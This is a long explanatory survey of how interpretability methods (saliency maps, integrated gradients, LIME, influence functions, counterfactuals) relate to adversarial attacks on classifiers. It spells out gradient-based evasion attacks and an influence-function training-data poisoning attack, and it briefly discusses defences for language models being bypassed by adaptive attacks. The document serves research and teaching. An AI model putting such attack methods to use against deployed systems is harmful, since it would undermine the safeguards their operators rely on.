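# What interpretability methods and adversarial attacks have in common, and what each field has borrowed from the other

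## What the two fields do and what they could share

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained machine learning model arrives at its outputs. Adversarial machine learning studies how attackers can make a model fail, usually by tampering with its inputs, and how to build models that resist such attacks. Both fields grew quickly in the 2010s, after deep neural networks became the standard tool for recognising images. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights in such a network until it gives the right answers, rather than relying on rules written by a person. Inspecting those weights doesn't show why the network gave an answer or how easily someone could change it.

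Interpretability and adversarial attacks have been linked since the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The paper opens with a finding about interpretation. Earlier researchers had tried to work out what a neuron represents by collecting the images that activate it most. Szegedy and colleagues found that these images did share a theme, but so did the images that most activated a random mixture of neurons, so the shared theme was no evidence that single neurons are especially meaningful. They then showed that changes too slight for a person to see could make a network misclassify an image. After such changes, the image classifier AlexNet labelled several unrelated pictures "ostrich".

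### Classifiers, scores and gradients

Most of the exact definitions concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. The input x is a list of numbers. For a greyscale image, the list contains one brightness value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write Z(x)ᵢ for the network's score for class i. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the model's label C(x) is the class with the highest probability.

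The gradient of a class score with respect to the input is a list as long as x itself. Each entry gives the rate at which the score would change if that one input variable rose slightly while the others stayed put. For a small change δ to the input,

Z(x + δ)ᵢ ≈ Z(x)ᵢ + ∇ₓZ(x)ᵢ · δ

where ∇ₓ stands for the gradient and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, computes the gradient in a single backward pass. In training the weights move; here they stay fixed and the question is what would happen if the input moved. The approximation holds only close to x.

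*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early paper on explaining image classifiers, interprets the size of the gradient at each pixel as showing which pixels need the least change to affect the score the most. An attacker could have described the gradient the same way.

### What attackers and defenders do

Suppose a model C correctly assigns an input x to class y. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) define an adversarial example as an input x′ that is close to x but that the model misclassifies. If the size limit is ε, x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) = t, where t is a wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand.

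The bars ‖ ‖ denote size, which can be measured in several ways. Carlini and Wagner describe the usual three. L0 counts how many pixels changed, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Researchers use all three as proxies for whether a person would still see the same thing, and Carlini and Wagner concede that none measures human perception perfectly.

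In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why invisible changes to an input can be enough to fool a model. If a linear model has n input variables and weights of average size m, moving every variable by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε·m·n. An equally faint perturbation therefore has a larger effect on an image with more pixels. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies this kind of perturbation to a neural network in one step. With ε at 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of a standard set of handwritten digits.

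Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack since Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it, repeats the step many times. Under an L∞ limit the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

L is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct class y a low probability. The attacker starts from x or a random point near it, computes the gradient of the loss, and moves every input variable by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any variable that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. A targeted attack lowers the loss for class t instead. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no other attack relying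 only on gradients would do much better.

All this assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, but can still attack the model because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. The attacker can train a substitute model on the target's outputs, attack the substitute, and try the results on the target.

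Defenders mainly use adversarial training or detection. Adversarial training runs the attack during training. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as two opposing optimisations. For each training example, the first finds the allowed perturbation δ that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) largest. The second adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average of these worst-case losses. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Detection leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second model that flags tampered inputs, so that the system can decline to answer.

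### What interpreters do

Interpretability has no equally tidy definition of success. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field into three threads that follow its changing aims: building models simple enough to understand by design, explaining why a model made a particular decision, and finding out how a network solves a general class of problems. Four kinds of interpretability method, most of them from the last two threads, closely resemble methods in adversarial research.

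Attribution gives each input variable a score for how much it mattered to one output. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and drew the result as an image called a saliency map. Other attribution methods, such as the widely used LIME, need no gradients. LIME queries the model on many variants of an input, fits a simple model to the outputs, and uses the simple model's coefficients as the scores.

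A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the outcome. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) gives the standard example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have secured the loan.

Activation maximisation searches for an input that most strongly activates a chosen part of the model, instead of analysing a given input. To see what a network had learned about a class i, Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to maximise Z(x)ᵢ − λ‖x‖², where Z(x)ᵢ is the raw score for the class and the second term keeps the pixel values from growing without limit. They used the raw score rather than the probability because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and maximising it produced poor images.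 The method came from a 2009 report led by Dumitru Erhan, who also co-wrote the paper that named adversarial examples.

The fourth kind of work examines the network's internals. Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, some researchers look for features, which are directions in the activations that each represent one property. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Other researchers trace circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that reproduce one of its behaviours.

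An attacker can tell immediately whether an attack worked by checking whether the label changed. It is harder to tell whether an explanation is right, because a wrong one can still look convincing. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) complain that researchers keep mistaking the hypotheses generated by interpretability methods for conclusions. This problem is one reason interpretability researchers have become interested in attacks.

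### The case for treating them together

Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, made the most systematic attempt to join the two literatures. They argue that many attacks and defences use interpretation, even where their inventors never described them that way. They sort interpretation methods into those that examine only how inputs relate to outputs and those that also examine the model's components, and review attacks and defences under each. Reversing an attribution gives a direction of attack. Activation maximisation produces an image for a class, and adding that image faintly to other images can push the model towards classifying them the same way. On the defence side, a developer who sees a model relying on evidence that makes no sense has found a likely weak point.

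Describing attacks as interpretations is a useful way to relate the two fields, but it needs care as history, because Liu and colleagues say that most adversarial research does not look at attacks this way. An attack can be redescribed as an interpretation even if nobody learned to attack by interpreting. They also say that a defender can take a senseless explanation as a sign of a weakness, but can't take a sensible one as proof that the model is safe.

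Stephen Casper, one of the authors of the *Toward Transparent AI* survey, went further in 2023 and called the studies of interpretability and adversaries inseparable, on the strength of four connections:

- Networks that are easier to interpret tend to be harder to attack, and networks that are harder to attack tend to be easier to interpret.
- Interpretability tools can guide the design of attacks, and an attack that works is good evidence that the tool revealed something true about the network.
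- Adversarial examples can themselves serve as interpretability tools, since each one reveals something about what the network responds to.
- Mechanistic interpretability and attacks that work through a model's internals are similar ways of tackling deception and other failures that seldom show up in training.

Räuker and colleagues had given a slightly different list a year earlier, which counted the two directions of the link between robustness and interpretability separately and left out deception. Neither list is enough to show that the two fields are "inseparable". Robustness and interpretability might increase together only because the same training methods smooth a network's behaviour and happen to help both. And the point about deception is that the fields share a purpose, which two quite different methods could serve.

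### Three meanings of "shared"

Part of the trouble is that claims of shared structure run together three things that call for different evidence.

An interpretability method and an attack may perform the same computation, which can be checked by writing out both procedures. The clearest example is the gradient, which a saliency map displays and an attack follows. A shared computation does not imply that one field influenced the other. The Szegedy and Simonyan papers both appeared in December 2013, and the Simonyan paper does not cite the Szegedy paper.

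Alternatively, a single property of trained networks may make them both hard to interpret and easy to attack. Testing this requires an experimenter to change the property and measure whether both effects change, because a correlation alone cannot settle the question. The leading candidate is superposition, in which a layer stores more internal features than it has dimensions, and which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes in its title.

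Finally, a tool from one field may serve the other's purpose. In an early example, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) takes saliency maps, which it describes as visualisation tools, and adapts them into "adversarial saliency maps" for choosing which pixels to change. A pixel scores zero if brightening it would lower the model's output for the target class or raise its combined output for the other classes. Otherwise, its score is the rate at which the target output rises multiplied by the rate at which the combined output for the others falls. The attacker changes the highest-scoring pixel and recomputes the map, repeating this until the label flips or the limit on changes is reached. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) uses explanations to defend a model. LIME identifies input variables that the model relies on for no good reason, and the developer masks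 them, penalises the model's sensitivity to them, retrains on attacked inputs and repeats the process. Attacks have also been aimed at explanations themselves, and Baniecki and Biecek (2023) survey this literature in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*.

The two fields have different aims even when the computation is identical. Liu and colleagues say the main difference is the human audience. An explanation has to be understandable to people, sometimes to people with no technical training, whereas a classic adversarial perturbation has to escape their notice. The two fields therefore run similar searches with different mathematical side conditions, as interpreters add terms that make the result legible and attackers add a limit that keeps it invisible. This difference is not absolute, because some attackers print conspicuous patches that fool a camera,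 and Vadillo and colleagues point out that once a user can see a model's explanation, an attacker may need to make the explanation persuasive too.

### When a borrowing counts

Resemblances between the two fields are easy to find, so a claim that one has benefited from the other should pass some tests. One test is whether the idea came from the other field or someone only noticed the likeness afterwards. Adversarial saliency maps pass this test because the paper names its source.

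A borrowed method should also be judged by whether it beats what the receiving field already had or soon built for itself, and the same example does less well on this test. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner had used direct optimisation to build attacks that they reported were never worse than earlier ones. Their L0 attack was the first published method to force chosen labels on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For defences, the natural comparison is with plain adversarial training. Many papers combine it with a new idea and credit the idea with the result, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. For a scheme like the LIME-guided one, which includes adversarial training among its steps, researchers therefore have to show what the explanations add.

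A borrowed defence should be tested against adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as attacks designed after the defence is fully specified, using all available knowledge of it. For example, defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner designed new attacks that succeeded every time. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues reported that few defences meant to withstand adaptive attacks had done so. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, yet Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one with techniques already in the literature.

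Language models make the test harder to apply. With an image classifier, anyone can check that the label changed and the perturbation stayed within ε. *Position* (2025) argues that the corresponding problems for language models are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate, and that progress had been slow even on small perturbations. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts over 50 published defences that adaptive attacks have bypassed, but predicts that outsiders will break far fewer of those built for language models, because the attacks take so much more time and computing power. A language-model defence may therefore have no published break only because nobody had the resources to attack it.

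## Gradients as explanations and as attacks

Interpretability researchers and attackers compute the same gradient, but the similarity of their methods depends on how they use it. A saliency map and the fast gradient sign method use gradients that differ only by a negative scalar factor. Other pairs of methods that surveys list alongside this one have less in common.

### The saliency map and the sign attack

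Liu and colleagues write f_c(x) for the probability that a model gives to the correct class c, and w_c for its gradient ∇ₓf_c at an input x₀. An interpreter draws the saliency map from w_c, while an attacker using the fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, L = −log f_c(x), and the chain rule gives

∇ₓL = −(1/f_c) · ∇ₓf_c

The factor 1/f_c is a positive number, so it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. The loss therefore rises fastest in the direction exactly opposite to w_c, and the perturbation is

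δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL) = −ε · sign(w_c)

A targeted attack towards a wrong class t lowers −log f_t, so its first step goes in the same direction as the gradient explanation for class t. Pan, Li and Zhu (2021) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* that the class probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero. The gradient that explains the correct class is therefore minus the sum of the gradients for all the wrong classes, which links untargeted attacks to targeted ones.

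The identity is exact for maps drawn from the probability. It is not exact for maps drawn from the raw class score Z_c, because softmax brings in the other classes:

∇ₓL = −∇ₓZ_c + Σⱼ fⱼ ∇ₓZⱼ

A pixel that raises every class score equally looks bright on a raw-score map, yet changing it gains the attacker nothing.

Oddly, the usual map and the usual attack keep complementary parts of the same gradient. Simonyan and colleagues drew the absolute value of each entry, while the sign attack uses only whether each entry is positive or negative. As a result, neither the map nor the perturbation contains enough information to reconstruct the other.

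The attacker drops the sizes of the entries in w_c because of how the perturbation is limited. Under an L∞ limit, each input variable can move by up to ε regardless of how far the others move, so the best linear attack moves every variable by the full ε. Under an L2 limit, the best direction is −w_c, which keeps the sizes. An attacker who may change only one pixel, by a fixed amount, should choose the brightest one on the saliency map.

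### A worked example

A model with three input variables might compute the score s(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and choose one class when the score is positive and another when it is negative. For the input (1, 2, 4), the score is 3 − 2 + 2 = 3. The gradient of the score is (3, −1, 0.5) at every input. A common attribution method multiplies each gradient entry by the value of its input variable.

| | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 | Total |
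|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 | 4 | |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sign attack at ε = 0.67 | −0.67 | +0.67 | −0.67 | |
| Effect of the attack on the score | −2 | −0.67 | −0.33 | −3 |

The sign attack lowers the score by (3 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 4.5ε. The score reaches zero at ε = 3/4.5 ≈ 0.67, when the input is roughly (0.33, 2.67, 3.33).

Gradient times input and the attack's effect weight the same variables differently. Variable 3 supplies two of the score's three points because its value is large, but the attacker gets only a ninth of the total drop from it. Variable 2 was already lowering the score, and the attacker increases it to lower the score further. To reach zero by changing a single variable, the attacker would have to lower variable 1 by 1, raise variable 2 by 3 or lower variable 3 by 6. How much a variable contributes to the score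 is therefore different from how much the score moves when that variable changes by a given amount, even in this model, where the gradient is the same at every point and neither calculation is an approximation.

### Gradients added up along a path

In a deep network the gradient varies from point to point, and at the input itself it can be misleading. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that rises until x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would vanish if x dropped to 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, deals with this by averaging gradients along a straight line. The paper (2017) defines the integrated gradient for variable i as

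IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output and x′ is a baseline that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, x receives the whole output. In the three-variable example, with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients reduce to gradient times input, (3, −2, 2). *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves that in one-layer networks, each variable's attribution is essentially proportional to its share of the change in the raw score.

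Liu and colleagues pair integrated gradients with iterative attacks because both compute gradients at a series of points, but this is only an analogy. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path fixed in advance, which starts at a baseline usually far from the input. An iterative attack uses each gradient only to choose the next step, stays within ε of the original input, and produces a changed input.

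But the two do have a mathematical fact in common. The gradients multiplied by the steps add up to the difference in output along any path from x′ to x, so completeness doesn't require a straight line. An attack traces such a path, and Pan and colleagues later integrated along one.

### Gradients averaged over a neighbourhood

SmoothGrad averages the gradients computed on many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Liu and colleagues relate SmoothGrad to attacks that take a random step before computing the gradient, and to defences that average a model's outputs over a region around the input.

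The link to the defences is close to an identity. The average of many gradients is the gradient of the average, so if η is the noise,

E[∇f(x + η)] = ∇E[f(x + η)]

A SmoothGrad map that keeps its signs is the ordinary gradient map of a smoothed model, which averages the original model's probabilities over the same noise. Reversing the map's signs gives the direction in which to attack the smoothed model. Region-based defences use roughly this kind of model, although some take a majority vote over labels instead of averaging probabilities.

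Random-start attacks resemble SmoothGrad less because they add noise but don't average gradients. The attacker takes the gradient at one random point near x, to move away from the area immediately around x where the surface is too rough for the gradient to be a useful guide.

Research on transferability offers a better match. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred attacks designed to transfer and tested them under common settings. One of these, variance tuning, takes the gradient at the current point and adds the difference between the average gradient nearby and that gradient. In their formulation, the point's own gradient cancels and the attacker steps along the neighbourhood average, which is SmoothGrad applied to the loss. They describe the attack without mentioning SmoothGrad, so the likeness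 may be apparent only in hindsight.

### Simple stand-ins for the model

Around an input x₀, LIME fits its simple model g to the real model f by minimising

Σ exp(−d(x₀, x′)) · (f(x′) − g(x′))²

over variants x′ of the input. The weight exp(−d) makes variants close to x₀ count for more, and LIME also penalises g for being complicated. An attacker can reverse the coefficients of a linear g and hope that an input that fools g also fools f.

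Liu and colleagues compare LIME with black-box attacks that use a substitute model. Both query a model without seeing its internals and fit a second model to its outputs. This comparison is also an analogy, because LIME's substitute is deliberately simple and holds only around one input, while an attacker's is often a full neural network that covers the whole task and can be reused for many attacks.

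LIME is closer to attacks in which the adversary estimates a gradient from the target's confidence scores. If g is linear and the variants lie close to x₀, LIME's coefficients are a gradient estimate. Liu and colleagues expect attacks that use this estimate to work on models without usable gradients, such as decision trees, and to weaken defences that only obscure the gradient. The drawback is that the attacker has to fit a new g for every input.

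### Following the gradient back into the training data

The gradient can also run through training itself. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wanted to trace a prediction to the training examples responsible for it. Removing each example and retraining would answer the question but takes far too long. They instead estimated what would happen to the loss on a test example if training gave slightly more weight to a training example z:

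I(z, z_test) = −∇_θL(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇_θL(z, θ̂)

θ̂ stands for the trained weights and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The last factor measures how strongly z pulls on the weights. Multiplying by the inverse of H converts that pull into a change in the weights, accounting for how strongly the rest of the data resists it. The first factor converts the change in the weights into a change in the test loss. With n training examples, removing z changes the test loss by about −I/n.

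In one case study, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether patients would return to hospital. They first removed 20 children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The learned coefficients didn't reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 input variables had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But for a randomly chosen child that the model got wrong, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to text, tracing predictions to training examples rather than highlighting words.

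To turn the explanation into an attack, Koh and Liang differentiated once more, this time with respect to the pixels of the training image:

I_pert(z, z_test)ᵀ = −∇_θL(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ₓ∇_θL(z, θ̂)

The result has one entry for each pixel of z. Read as an explanation, it is a saliency map over a training image for a prediction about some other image. Read as an attack, it is the direction in which to alter the training image so that the model gets the other image wrong. The update has the same form as PGD:

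z ← Π( z + α · sign(I_pert(z, z_test)) )

The projection Π kept each altered image identical to the original after rounding to 8-bit colour, and Koh and Liang retrained the model after every step.

They tried the attack on a network that was trained on 1,800 images to separate dogs from fish and classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Each attack targeted one of those 591 images and used its own altered training set. Altering one training image flipped the prediction for 335 of them (57%), altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. In a further attack, one altered training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of the first author's dog.

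The ideas did not simply pass from explanation to attack. Influence functions come from the robust statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. Koh and Liang say that their attack is mathematically equivalent to one that Biggio and colleagues devised in 2012 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, without thinking in terms of influence. That earlier attack needed visible changes to the training images, whereas Koh and Liang made the changes invisible and attacked an accurate neural network.

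The formula's accuracy in deep networks is more doubtful. Its derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached the minimum, and deep networks satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang checked the estimates against actual retraining on a convolutional network and found a correlation of 0.86, but that network had only 2,616 parameters. In the dog and fish experiment, they trained only the top layer of a large network, which amounts to logistic regression, a case the theory covers well.

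Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that influence function estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues also found that the estimates poorly matched the effect of retraining, and argued that influence functions approximate a different quantity.

This matters more for interpretation than for attacks. Koh and Liang's attack includes retraining, which shows the attacker whether the label flipped, so a rough estimate is enough. Someone who uses influence scores to identify the responsible training examples normally skips retraining, because the method is meant to avoid it, and so has nothing to check the results against.

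### Attributions that guide attacks

Attackers have benefited most from attributions when trying to make attacks transfer from one network to another. For their benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues computed perturbations for 1,000 images on one network, ResNet-50, and tested them on eight ordinary models, including ResNet-50 itself, and on five defences. Taking repeated steps along the sign of the gradient fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, but the average success rate over all thirteen targets was only 27.7%. Such an attack exploits quirks of the network it was computed on. An attribution could help by identifying features that other networks are likely to rely on too.

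Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, took this approach with the activations in a middle layer. They reasoned that networks trained for the same task respond to similar properties of an object, and that each also picks up noise of its own. Their attack works as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the image and blank out a random share of the pixels in each.
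2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the middle layer's activations.
3. Average the gradients, so that responses peculiar to the network tend to cancel, and use the average as a set of weights.
4. Perturb the image to lower the weighted sum of the activations, which suppresses those that support the correct class and strengthens those that count against it.

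This raised the success rate over the best earlier attacks by an average of 9.5% against ordinary models and 12.8% against adversarially trained models. For images perturbed on the network Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4, the success rate was 83.5%, compared with 41.6% for a standard attack that adds momentum, a running average of past gradients, to the sign steps. On Inception-v3 itself, the new attack did slightly worse than the standard one, succeeding 98.3% of the time compared with 100%. This fits Wang, Guo and colleagues' explanation, since an attack that gives up exploiting a network's quirks should work less well on that network.

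They also tested whether the averaging mattered. The full method did much better in every case than an attack that distorted the activations without weights and one that took its weights from the raw gradient of the clean image.

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) borrowed more directly from the attribution literature, which they credit. They argued that gradients at the original input suffer from the flatness that integrated gradients were invented to address, so they applied integrated gradients to the neurons of a middle layer, along a path from a black image to the real one. The exact computation would have taken nearly a million gradient operations at each point on the path. They assumed that two of the terms vary independently along the path, which reduced a neuron's attribution to the change in its activation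 from the black image to the real one, multiplied by the average gradient along the path.

The gain over the 2021 attack was small against undefended models and larger against defended ones. With images perturbed using Inception-v3, the success rate rose from 71.6% to 77.1% against an undefended ResNet, and from 20.0% to 31.5% against the adversarially trained model that was hardest to fool.

Other researchers use integrated gradients directly in the attack step. *IWA* (2021) does so for white-box attacks, on the grounds that an integrated-gradients map of a handwritten 4 looks more precise than the raw gradient. A more precise-looking map is weak evidence for a stronger attack, and plain iterative attacks already succeed almost every time when the attacker has the model. Attacks meant to transfer to other models have more room to improve, and *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable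 Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* (2024) traces the use of integrated gradients in them to papers from 2022 and 2023. The 2023 attack, MIG, combines integrated gradients with momentum.

In the 2026 benchmark, MIG averaged 47.9%, against 38.3% for momentum alone, so borrowing integrated gradients does help. But at least five attacks in the same category did better without being based on an attribution method. Variance tuning reached 52.7%, and the best of the five, which also uses gradients from around the current point, reached 67.9%. This comparison covers only attacks that change how the attacker computes the gradient step, so it does not rank the attacks on middle layers.

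### Attacks that produce attributions

Interpretability researchers have also borrowed from adversarial attacks. Rahnama and Tseng (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, inferred the relative importance of input variables from how an attack on the network behaves. A year later, Pan and colleagues replaced the path in integrated gradients with the path of an attack.

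They wanted to avoid having to choose a baseline. A black image and an image of white noise both seem to convey no information, yet they can lead to different explanations, and a black baseline makes it hard to attribute a prediction to dark objects. In one photograph, integrated gradients failed to highlight the body of an elephant in shadow. An adversarial example doesn't require the same choice, because the model and the input determine where it lies.

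Their method, adversarial gradient integration, chooses a wrong class and takes signed gradient steps that raise its probability until the label changes or the method reaches its step limit. At each step, it credits each pixel with the drop in the correct class's probability caused by the change in that pixel. It then sums these credits over multiple wrong classes (20 in the main experiments). The attribution for a single wrong class can also be informative. For example, the network relied only on the koala to distinguish it from toilet tissue, but also used the tree trunk to distinguish it from a polecat.

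With only two classes, the method sums ordinary saliency maps along the attack path. The gradients of the two probabilities are exact opposites, so a signed step that raises one class credits every pixel with ε times the absolute gradient of the other. In the three-variable example, this gives (2, 0.67, 0.33), which is the attack's effect from the table with the signs reversed. Variable 2, which counts against the score in gradient times input, now counts in its favour. With more classes, the gradients are no longer exact opposites, so credits can be negative.

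Pan and colleagues justify the path with the claim, false in general, that steepest ascent in pixel space corresponds to a straight line, and so to the shortest route, in the network's last hidden layer. If J is the matrix of derivatives of that layer with respect to the pixels, and W holds the weights from the layer to the class score, a step along the pixel gradient JᵀW moves the layer by JJᵀW. That is parallel to W only in special cases, and using signed steps bends the path further. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from its results.

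Pan and colleagues scored it with two tests on 1,000 images. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores pixels in order of attribution, so a good explanation should bring the correct class back quickly and score high. The deletion test removes pixels from the original image in the same order, so a good explanation should score low.

| Method | Insertion, Inception-v3 | Deletion, Inception-v3 | Insertion, ResNet-152 | Deletion, ResNet-152 |
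|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.407 | 0.056 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Adversarial, 1 wrong class | 0.408 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
| Adversarial, 20 wrong classes | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |

The full method has the best insertion scores and the worst deletion scores on both networks. Pan and colleagues set the deletion scores aside because they are all small, and small values are not very informative when adversarial effects are present. That is reasonable, but it leaves only the insertion test to support the method, and on Inception-v3 the method beats a plain saliency map in that test by only 0.024.

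One successor, *IG2* (2024), refers in its full title to integrated gradients on an "iterative gradient path". Another, *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), computed attributions from ten transfer attacks. It reported average improvements of 7.57% over AttEXplore, the earlier method it built on, and 32.62% over other leading methods, again on insertion and deletion.

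One of the attacks that improved their attributions was MIG, which had itself adapted integrated gradients from an explanation method into an attack. *DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) went from attack to explanation and back. It attributes a model's output to hidden neurons along an adversarial path, then uses the result to guide a transfer attack. Four people worked on both papers, so some of this borrowing between the fields took place within a single group.

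Attack paths have not become standard in attribution methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, lists five that rely on paths, and none of those paths follows an attack. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) keeps a path but reweights the gradients along it, because imperceptible changes to an input can greatly change an integrated-gradients map. This method improves stability about 47-fold on average over the next-best method.

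### Whether a good attack direction is a good explanation

Repeated signed steps along the raw gradient fool the attacked model nearly every time, but the raw gradient does poorly as an explanation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares the raw gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on eight measures, and the raw gradient comes last of the three on all of them. In the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, it scores 0.556, against 0.635 for integrated gradients and 0.789 for SmoothGrad.

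*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives another reason to doubt that the paths attackers use are suitable for interpretability. Its path from baseline to input changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, for example the lowest 10% at each step. Attackers look for the places where the output changes fastest, which this path avoids for as long as possible. The resulting maps were much less noisy and outperformed those of related methods in nearly every experiment.

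But the pointing game assumes that the model relies on the object, which weakens the objection. A model may instead be sensitive to faint patterns spread over the whole image, and the success of sign attacks suggests that many models are. In that case, a noisy gradient map accurately records local sensitivity, and a tidy map centred on the object omits some of it. Adversarial training tends to make the raw gradient look clearer, which also suggests that some of the noise comes from the model rather than the explanation method.

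The kind of attack also affects how much its success reveals about a model. An attacker with direct access to the model can exploit any quirk it has, so success reveals little about what the model generally relies on. An attack that transfers has to exploit something that several models share. As explanations in the pointing game, the three methods rank from worst to best as the raw gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Their nearest counterparts among attacks rank in the same order in the transfer benchmark, at 38.3%, 47.9% and 52.7%. Three methods are too few to establish a rule, and the insertion test doesn't fit the pattern, since it ranks the plain saliency map well above integrated gradients. Still, averaging seems to help in both settings, plausibly because it removes irregularities specific to one network at one point.

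Insertion and deletion scores have a different weakness. Deleting pixels until the probability collapses is a kind of attack, so a ranking that finds the model's weak spots can score well without identifying what the model uses on ordinary images. Zhu and colleagues say adversarial gradient integration may similarly focus too much on sensitivity to small perturbations and neglect what matters in normal inputs. Yet they judge their own attack-based attributions by insertion and deletion, so those attributions may have the same fault despite the reported gains.

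## Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks both produce a changed input, so the two fields are more alike here than in attribution. The best-known method for finding counterfactuals and two well-known attacks solve nearly the same problem, and in a linear model they can be made to give the same answer. Researchers disagree about what this similarity implies.

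### Three searches for a nearby input

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 as a way to explain an algorithm's decision to the person affected without revealing how the algorithm works.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, write the method in terms of the model's raw score f(x) and a target score s. Wachter's method looks for the input x′ that minimises

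(f(x′) − s)² + λ · d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the score is near its target, and the second is small when x′ is near x. λ sets the weight given to distance. With two classes, s = 0 is the decision boundary, where the model gives each class a probability of one half.

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises

c · ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′)

while keeping every input variable between 0 and 1. The loss ℓ is zero once the model chooses the target class. Before that, in the version Carlini and Wagner recommended, it is the gap between the highest rival score and the target's score. The weight c is on the output term here, so raising c has the same sort of effect as lowering λ.

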